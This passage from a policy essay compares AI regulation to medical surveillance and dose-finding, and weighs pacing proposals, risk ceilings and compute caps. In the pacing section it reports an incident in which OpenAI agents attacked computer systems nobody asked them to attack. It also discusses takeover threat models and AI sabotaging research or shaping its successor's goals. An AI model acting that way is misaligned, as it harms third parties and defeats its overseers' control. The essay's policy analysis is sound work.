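One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit this danger. They rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the same argument, likened the strategy to expectant management, in which doctors watch a patient before deciding whether to treat, but doubted that it could work in the United States. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can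 fire the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff.

### Waiting to legislate

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies the theory of investment under uncertainty to lawmaking. He says that regulators, like firms, hold an option to act later, and that lawmakers who rush to keep up with technology give up that option. He adds that American agencies can already do a lot in the meantime. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents are relevant to AI, and agencies can recall products and prosecute companies that deceive consumers.

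Rinehart doesn't estimate the harm that waiting could do, and it isn't clear how much regulators would learn in the meantime. If companies don't have to disclose what their systems can do, officials may know little more in two years than they do today. A reporting law would therefore make Rinehart's option to wait more valuable. He writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, but the reporting rules that Winter and Bullock propose are meant to detect risks early.

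The three versions would leave a government in different positions if it suddenly needed to stop a dangerous project. Under Winter and Bullock's version, it would have inspectors and several years of reports. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's, it would have better-defended hospitals and power grids, but more people might have powerful open models. Under Rinehart's, it would have to rely on existing agencies and laws, which legislators wrote mostly for other purposes.

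### Evidence of overtreatment

Doctors have tested active surveillance in large randomized trials. Between 1999 and 2009, researchers in the British ProtecT trial offered blood tests to men aged 50 to 69. They randomly assigned 1,643 men with prostate cancer that hadn't spread to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened after a median of 15 years. Donovan and colleagues described the side effects in 2016.

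| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Needed pads for leaking urine after 6 months | 4% | 46% | 5% |
| Needed pads after 6 years | 8% | 17% | 4% |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer are small enough to be due to chance. Early treatment halved the share of men whose cancer spread, so monitoring did carry some harm. For every 100 men, assigning surgery instead of monitoring prevented about 5 cases of spread but left about 42 more men needing pads for urine leakage six months later. Men assigned to monitoring could still be treated later. About 61% eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, many of them after gaining years without side effects.

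The American COMET trial studied women with low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells in the milk ducts that may never become invasive cancer. *Active Monitoring With or Without Endocrine Therapy for Low-Risk Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* (Hwang et al., 2025) compared 484 women assigned to standard care, which includes surgery, with 473 assigned to monitoring every six months. After two years, 5.9% of the standard-care group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had invasive cancer in the affected breast. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept monitoring if its cancer rate was less than 5 percentage points higher than that of standard care, and it easily met that standard.

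This is weaker evidence than ProtecT. Two years is a short time for a slow disease, and only 264 of the women in the surgery group had the operation. Surgeons also find small invasive cancers that scans miss, so some of the monitored women may have cancers that doctors haven't found yet. About 70% of the monitored women took drugs that block hormones, so the trial supports monitoring combined with a mild treatment more than monitoring alone.

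South Korea shows what can happen when doctors look hard for a disease and treat whatever they find. After the government began a national cancer screening program in 1999, many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as a cheap extra. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*, found that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, but deaths from the disease stayed at about 300 to 400 a year. Nearly all the patients were treated, usually by removing the whole thyroid. Of those who had surgery, 11% lost normal control of their blood calcium and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord.

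Ahn and colleagues used national statistics rather than a randomized trial, but a real epidemic of thyroid cancer would almost certainly have killed more people. At least a third of adults have tiny thyroid cancers, most of which never cause trouble. The scans detected real cancers, and the harm came from treating all of them. When a group of doctors campaigned against the screening in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about 35% within a year. People who want governments to monitor AI more closely should expect a similar problem. Inspectors who search harder will find more worrying behavior, and someone will have to decide in advance which findings require action.

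### What active surveillance needs

Surveillance suits these cancers because most of them grow slowly, doctors can repeat the tests, and treatment usually still works when a test shows that the disease has progressed. The three conditions depend on one another. Suppose a dangerous tumor remains curable for three years after scans can first detect it, each scan has a 60% chance of finding it, and the patient has a scan every six months. If the hospital can operate within six months of a positive scan, five scans can catch the tumor in time, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

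If the hospital has a two-year waiting list, only the first two scans are early enough to help, and the chance of missing the tumor rises to 16%. If the tumor grows three times as fast and is curable for only a year, a hospital with a six-month wait has one useful scan and misses 40% of cases. If the wait is longer than a year, monitoring can't save anybody, however good the scans are.

More frequent testing can make up for some of the lost time. With monthly scans, doctors would have six chances to catch the fast-growing tumor instead of one, and they would miss fewer than 1% of cases. But this assumes that each scan fails independently. If the tumor is somewhere the scanner can't detect it, all six scans will miss it, and the chance of failure stays at 40%.

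In *restriction as treatment*, Winter and Bullock want to shorten the delay between a warning and restrictions. A government that already has inspectors, legal authority and secure ways of sharing information could act on a warning sooner, so more of its tests would come early enough to be useful. Resilience would reduce the harm when a warning came too late, at least for cyberattacks and epidemics, but it would do much less against a superintelligence that could defeat every defense at once.

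### The harms of restricting AI

ProtecT is evidence against early surgery because surgery did measurable harm. The evidence that limits on AI do harm is uneven. Bostrom and others fear a badly designed pause, and critics describe several ways restrictions could do harm.

The most direct harm from strong early measures is the loss of AI's benefits, which people can measure for some uses. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* in Fortune (2026), Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. A city that keeps such cars off its roads is probably accepting injuries it could have avoided. But this is evidence about restricting a finished product. A limit on training more powerful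 general systems would leave existing driverless cars on the road, and the harm it would do depends on benefits that nobody has yet seen.

Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power as a warning. They believe that regulation made it too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. Deaths from air pollution are well documented, but the share due to regulation depends on a guess about what power companies would otherwise have built. Still, the case shows that a safety rule can lead to deaths that the regulator never has to count.

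There is good evidence that rules about technology go out of date. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock use the case to argue for definitions that regulators can update. But the case shows how a rule can fail to cover a powerful system, which is undertreatment. To show overtreatment, they would need a rule that kept restricting systems after everybody knew they were harmless.

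Some buyers can also get around restrictions. A Bloomberg report summarized in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes advanced Nvidia chips in at least two Chinese data centers, although the United States had not approved them for export to China. This does not show that the controls have failed to slow China down. Winter and Bullock also doubt that limits in democracies would reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, because they expect authoritarian states to carry on. Their concern is reasonable for a halt in one country, but it depends on a forecast of how other governments would behave, and it applies much less to a treaty that includes China.

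The fear that governments will abuse their powers has some recent support. The US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its AI. Winter and Bullock see this as punishment for a legal position in a contract negotiation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a California court ruled one designation unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law. However, the government used powers it already had, so the absence of AI safety laws did not protect the company.

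Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI will keep getting stricter, and their main historical example is encryption. In the 1990s, the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode supports the claim that governments restrict useful technologies out of exaggerated fear, but it is also evidence against the claim that they never lift the restrictions.

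Kapoor and Narayanan's other main worry is that keeping AI in few hands depends on a single barrier. If somebody steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one, a society that relied on that barrier will have built few other defenses. They add that when most products run on a few companies' models, one flaw affects many products at once, as when worms spread through millions of Windows computers. They also expect safety research to suffer if only those companies' employees can study the best systems. These mechanisms are plausible and have precedents in computer security, but nobody has measured their effect on AI risk. A government that restricts AI could also reduce the danger of relying on one barrier by paying for resilience at the same time.

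The evidence is therefore strongest on the harms of badly designed rules and of limits on particular products. For a worldwide halt, any estimate of H, the harm to healthy patients in the threshold formula, is conjecture, whether high or low.

### When doctors treat before they are sure

Sepsis can kill within hours, and the laboratory tests to identify the infection take a day or more. Doctors therefore often give antibiotics before they know whether the patient has an infection. Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York and found that each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in the hospital.

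The harm from delaying treatment depends on how ill the patient is. *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (Liu et al., 2017) examined 35,000 patients in northern California. An hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with a rise in mortality of 0.3 percentage points for patients with the mildest form of sepsis, but 1.8 points for those in septic shock, whose blood pressure had collapsed.

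Neither study was a randomized trial, and patients who get antibiotics late may differ from the others in ways that also affect survival. In *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis*, Alam and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 2,672 Dutch patients to receive antibiotics in the ambulance or wait for usual care in the hospital. The ambulance group got the drugs about an hour and a half sooner, yet 8% of patients in each group died within 28 days. Few patients in the trial were in shock, so it doesn't show that speed is unimportant for the sickest patients.

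International guidelines from 2021 reflect this difference. They advise doctors to give antibiotics within an hour if the patient may be in septic shock. If the patient isn't in shock and the diagnosis is uncertain, they allow up to three hours for a rapid investigation. Even when a disease can progress quickly, doctors take time to test if the patient's condition permits.

Treating so early means treating many people who don't have the disease. Klein Klouwenberg and colleagues (2015) reviewed 2,579 admissions of patients treated for sepsis in Dutch intensive care units. They judged in retrospect that 13% had no infection and another 30% only possibly had one. Doctors accept this because a few days of antibiotics do most patients little harm, and they can stop the drugs when the test results come back. They would not remove an organ on the same evidence. Fast-moving danger is therefore a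 much better argument for AI restrictions that governments can quickly lift than for ones they can't.

The treatment threshold can include the time available. Take the strong treatment again, with B = 20 and H = 3. Suppose a doctor can either give it at once or watch the patient and treat after an alarm, and let c be the share of sick patients she would catch in time. If there are no false alarms, watching gains 20 × c × p on average, and treating at once is better when

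p > 3 / (3 + 20 × (1 − c)).

If a doctor would catch 95% of sick patients in time by watching them, she should treat at once only if the probability of disease is above 75%. The threshold falls to 27% if she would catch 60%, and to 18% if she would catch 30%, which is close to the 13% that applies when watching is useless. Two doctors who disagree only about how fast a disease progresses can therefore reach opposite decisions for most patients.

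### How much time is left

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

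The study changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

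These forecasts can change fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. By November, their group thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of this size had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model. A surprise that large is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but also to doubt that the forecasters' models are reliable.

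Other observers think the update goes too far. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. Both refer to the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes successfully 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

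Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that these forecasts often combine: how soon AI will do all the work of AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He thinks the METR study strongly supports an earlier date for full automation but only moderately supports continued acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

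Kapoor and colleagues question whether AI is close to automating research. They see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with answers a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended ones, and most tests of AI research ability use checkable tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer systems, so the evidence could soon change.

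Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two groups are discussing different events. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to do certain work inside an AI company, while Kapoor and colleagues describe how quickly hospitals, courts and businesses will change. Both could be right, since a company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and most hospitals could still take 20 years to reorganize around AI.

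The speed of adoption is the wrong basis for timing restrictions against some of the worst dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. A misaligned system inside the company that built it wouldn't have to wait either. Their case for surveillance against those dangers depends on defenders keeping up with attackers and on research itself remaining hard to automate. The lessons of electrification support neither assumption. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects might be gradual at first even if AI is unlike any earlier technology. If so, slow adoption today is weak evidence that AI's later effects will be slow too.

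Monitoring also requires someone to recognize a warning. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The company and its outside reviewer disagreed about whether the warning should have been triggered. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so such disputes may become more common.

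If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will take decades, governments have time to test measures repeatedly and correct their mistakes. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments may have about a year, and Winter and Bullock say that building the necessary institutions takes longer than that. Suppose monitoring would catch a real danger in time in 95% of cases if progress is slow and 30% if it is fast. Someone who thinks the two speeds are equally likely, and danger equally likely at either speed, should expect monitoring to catch a real danger in time in 62.5% of cases. With the strong treatment above, she should act at once if the probability of danger is over 29%, while someone certain that progress will be slow would wait until it passed 75%. Being unsure about the speed therefore justifies acting on much weaker evidence of danger.

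Advocates of close monitoring would have a stronger case if they specified what would make them switch to stronger measures. In the COMET trial, a finding of invasive cancer meant surgery. Winter and Bullock say only that strong regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, and Narayanan and Kapoor would change course if the trajectory of AI changed. Winter and Bullock also suggest that legislators pass rules now that take effect only when a specified event occurs, which could fill this gap. For example, a legislature could require a pause in training once independent reviewers found that AI could carry out open-ended research without human help. It would have to choose the reviewers in advance and give them access to unreleased systems. Otherwise, disputes over whether the event had happened could cause the delay the rule was meant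 to prevent.

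## The case for limiting the pace step by step

Doctors often start a drug at a low dose and adjust it as they see how the patient responds. Some people want governments to restrict AI in the same way, by slowing frontier development somewhat now, slowing it further if the danger grows, and relaxing the limits if safety research catches up. This approach became known as *pacing* in 2026. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) contrasts it with a pause, which he thinks could leave people worse off when development resumed. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

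A medium treatment can be better than either a mild or a strong one. In the running example, the mild treatment gives the sick 12 months and takes 0.2 months from the healthy, while the strong one gives 20 and takes 3. A medium treatment might give 17 and take 1. It would be better than the mild treatment when the probability of illness is above 0.8 / 5.8, or 14%, and the strong treatment would be better still above 2 / 5, or 40%. Without the medium treatment, the strong one was best above 26%. Effective pace limits would therefore raise the probability of danger needed to justify a halt. But if the medium treatment gave the sick only 13 months, it would never be the best choice.

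### How a drug trial finds the dose

When doctors first test a new cancer drug in people, they don't know how much a patient can tolerate. In a common design, they give a low dose to three patients and watch them for a few weeks. If nobody has a severe side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one patient does have a severe side effect, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if all three tolerate it. Once two patients on the same dose have severe side effects, the doctors stop raising it and usually recommend the next lower dose.

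Such small groups make mistakes likely. If a dose severely harms half of all patients, doctors following these rules will still move to a higher one 17% of the time. The method is tolerable because side effects usually appear within weeks, and at doses that don't kill most patients. It would fail for a drug that killed patients without earlier warning signs, which is roughly how advocates of a halt expect superintelligence to behave.

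In *restriction as treatment*, the dose is how strongly governments intervene, and they would raise it until they had the danger under control or the restrictions did too much harm. AI development also resembles a dose-finding trial, with each more capable system as a higher dose. Pacing proposals draw on both comparisons. A cap on computing power is a dose of restriction, and a compulsory wait between successive systems works like the weeks of observation in a trial.

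### From disclosure to slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, twice recommended stronger safety measures in 2026 than he had before. In June, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why his company had so far supported only disclosure laws and other preparatory measures. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so strict rules would probably have missed the most important ones. Now that AI could find serious weaknesses in software, he wanted rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block models that failed. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but advised against adopting them before the dangers appeared.

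Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June, reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. Anthropic wanted companies and governments to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead, and a joint pause would be hard to check because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but did not propose answers.

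In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

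By September, Amodei wanted to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably, and in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared a more capable group with similar goals could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models give safety researchers something useful to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

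Adjusting a dose should work this way, with stronger treatment after worse symptoms. But Amodei changed his mind in only three months, and in June he had warned that Congress can take several years to act. If every increase requires a new law, the dose will always be too low for a danger that grows within months, so legislators would have to let a regulator adjust it.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei still opposed a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get ahead and that companies can build AI safely.

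### Four ways to slow the leading companies

In August, the AI Futures Project set out four options for the United States. It suggested starting with the simplest and moving toward ones that would work better but take more preparation.

The simplest option is for the government to temporarily forbid companies to improve their most capable models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models. Companies would keep earning money, and inspectors would have a fairly simple rule to check. But companies might still prepare training data for later, so the AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap.

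A second option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. The government could start with a 5% minimum and raise it once the system seemed to work. However, companies might keep their best methods out of research they had to publish, which could make it less relevant to their real systems.

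The third option restricts which AI can do AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improved, the further those models would be behind the newest ones, so the rule would become stricter as progress accelerated and do little if progress stayed slow. This might make it acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. The rule would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its goals. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares, but not both.

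Under the fourth option, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk each company would pose over a coming period. The government would set a maximum, such as 1% per company per month. A company could stay below it by slowing down, using a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. In August, the AI Futures Project considered this the best system in principle.

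Proposals from November show how much the dose matters. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies publish how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check it, and then move much of that compute away from capability research. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64% to 19% of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of Amodei's waiting period and of two voluntary steps by Anthropic: an experimental 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay to a large training run.

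| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 1 year |

The first three figures are medians from Lifland's model, which he describes as very uncertain. He assumes that companies apply the waiting periods to every improvement, not just to major new models. The last figure is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap that starts in January 2027. Postponing a training run does little because the company's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime.

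### What a 1% monthly ceiling permits

The AI Futures Project explains its 1% figure with an example covering the period between an AI that can do all of a company's programming and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. With a limit on risk, the United States could lower that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

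Suppose there are three leading companies and each has a 1% chance of causing a takeover every month. Over 17 months that makes 51 chances, and the probability that at least one of them ends in disaster is

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%.

The result depends on how long the period lasts. Pacing is meant to lengthen it, and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could accept a delay of about a year. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would permit a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each company would have to keep its risk below about 0.6% a month. A monthly ceiling therefore needs either a time limit or a separate limit on total risk.

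Even 1% a month is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is almost 14,000 times that rate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its threshold is enormous but thinks companies might struggle to meet it when AI is changing so quickly.

### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines whether a regulator can guarantee limits on both danger and delay. In his model, a company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Danger comes from two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, and it accumulates every month. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how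 far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

Suppose that existing AI systems carry a 1% risk of disaster each month (the state hazard) and that moving to the next system adds a one-time risk of 5% (the step hazard). The chance of disaster is about 10% if the move takes six months and 16% if it takes a year. Slowing down therefore raises the risk unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues.

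Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock. Methods that researchers develop on today's systems go on protecting people from later ones. If S is the stock of knowledge, the hazard per month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S),

where step hazard is measured per unit of capability and speed is the capability gained per month. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the danger.

His main scenario takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project. The ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

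Without any safety knowledge, the last system in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, a rate at which disaster would arrive after about 11 days on average. This is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard almost six times. If the company put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

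The two promises are therefore compatible if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only 57% as productive, the safety work would take all 30 months and leave no compute for building the system. Below 57%, no policy can fulfil both promises. A regulator who can't rule out such low productivity has to loosen the ceiling or accept a longer delay.

Gan then considers a policy in which the company first puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat its original development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the other 87.5% into safety. Every advance arrives exactly a year late, and the company keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

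At that 69% level, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. The chance is 2% if safety research is as productive as assumed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, but they get nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that long without outside money. A regulator who was sure that productivity was no lower than assumed could choose a version with 7.5 months of safety research at the start and some service for customers throughout the development that follows. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value over five years, though still about half over the first two, and the risk of catastrophe would be 8%.

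These numbers follow from a set of judgments, and Gan says they aren't estimates. He chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a different policy. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The 75% is also far above most forecasts. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the ceiling and the productivity stayed the same, the minimum time for safety work would fall from 17 months to about 6, and both promises would be much easier to keep.

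In the model, disappointing safety research leads to delay under a risk ceiling and to more danger under fixed shares of compute. With a ceiling, the company falls 25 months behind its original path if the research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. With fixed shares, the dates don't depend on how the research turns out, but if it achieved nothing, minimum shares that slowed development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. A government should therefore prefer fixed shares if it mainly fears a foreign rival and a ceiling if it mainly fears AI itself.

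### Can anyone measure the risk?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development requires: making new systems safe, judging how dangerous they are, and holding back when necessary. A risk ceiling relies heavily on the ability to judge danger. Assessors can't estimate the risk of an AI takeover by counting cases, as doctors in a dose-finding trial can with severe side effects, and outside reviews such as METR's have not put a number on the risk.

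The AI Futures Project would use a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. This would reduce the influence of one careless or biased assessor, but it would not correct an error they all share. If they all underestimated the risk by a factor of three, they would approve a company with a true risk of 3% a month. In the project's own example, the average risk at full speed is only about 2.6% per company, so the ceiling would then restrain companies only late in development, when the danger was well above average.

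The AI Futures Project foresaw that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe. By the end of November, the group had turned against this method for the time being. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) discusses a version in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis, under great pressure to let progress continue, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. He compares the method to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

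Limits on compute largely avoid this problem, because auditors can check how a company uses its chips without knowing how dangerous its models are. They are also harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on compute applies to every company equally. The American government's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. But compute is a poor measure of danger, and a company with a safe method would have to slow down as much as a reckless one.

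Lifland accepts that governments would have to make disputed judgments about which models to block. He would still give them that power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises the same worry about Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's conduct partly supports both sides. It has invited in outside evaluators and adopted the 14-day wait, but ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company's development was speeding up while Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

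### Does slowing down gain time at the right stage?

Another weakness of a fixed limit on compute is that most of the extra time would come while AI was still fairly weak, according to the AI Futures Project. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. Bostrom recommends a late pause for a similar reason.

In Gan's model, acting early is mostly better. With the usual amount of safety research, a one-month pause reduces the danger if it starts right away but increases it if it starts after about 16 months. By then the existing system is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. In Bostrom's model, all the danger comes at launch, so researchers can study a finished system without risk before then. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends partly on how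 well a company can contain a powerful system it hasn't released.

The best time to pause also depends on how well safety methods carry over to stronger systems. Suppose half of safety knowledge becomes useless over the course of development, and safety research becomes three times as productive. In Gan's model, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is then a little after month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Even under these assumptions, which favor waiting, starting too early adds only a little risk, so a government unsure of the right moment has reason to act sooner.

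Early limits, like a halt, could let chips pile up, and companies could then advance very quickly afterward. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing, because the company later spends less time at each dangerous level. But Gan assumes that a step forward is equally dangerous however fast a company takes it. If haste makes companies careless, the pause could raise the risk instead.

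Supporters of pacing also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China refused, and then as slowly as the competition permitted. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their own cap would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to reach a more lasting agreement.

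## Whether waiting or using AI teaches more about its dangers

Slowing down for a year is of little use if nobody learns anything in that time, so each of the four positions depends on a belief about how people learn about AI's dangers. People who want a halt in order to learn more expect researchers to make progress without stronger systems. Bostrom would build the powerful system first because he thinks researchers will learn most by studying it just before release. Supporters of close monitoring expect harms to appear in use, early enough to correct. Supporters of pacing expect to learn partly from having more time and partly from experience.

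*Learning by waiting* means getting information that arrives with time, whether or not people use the technology more. *Learning by doing* means getting information only by developing the technology further or using it more widely. Economists have modeled both for AI, and the two kinds of learning lead to nearly opposite recommendations.

### When time brings the answer

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will strike at some unknown date, and from then on the technology will harm every industry that uses it. Only some of those industries will be able to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, since an AI that writes better also writes more convincing disinformation.

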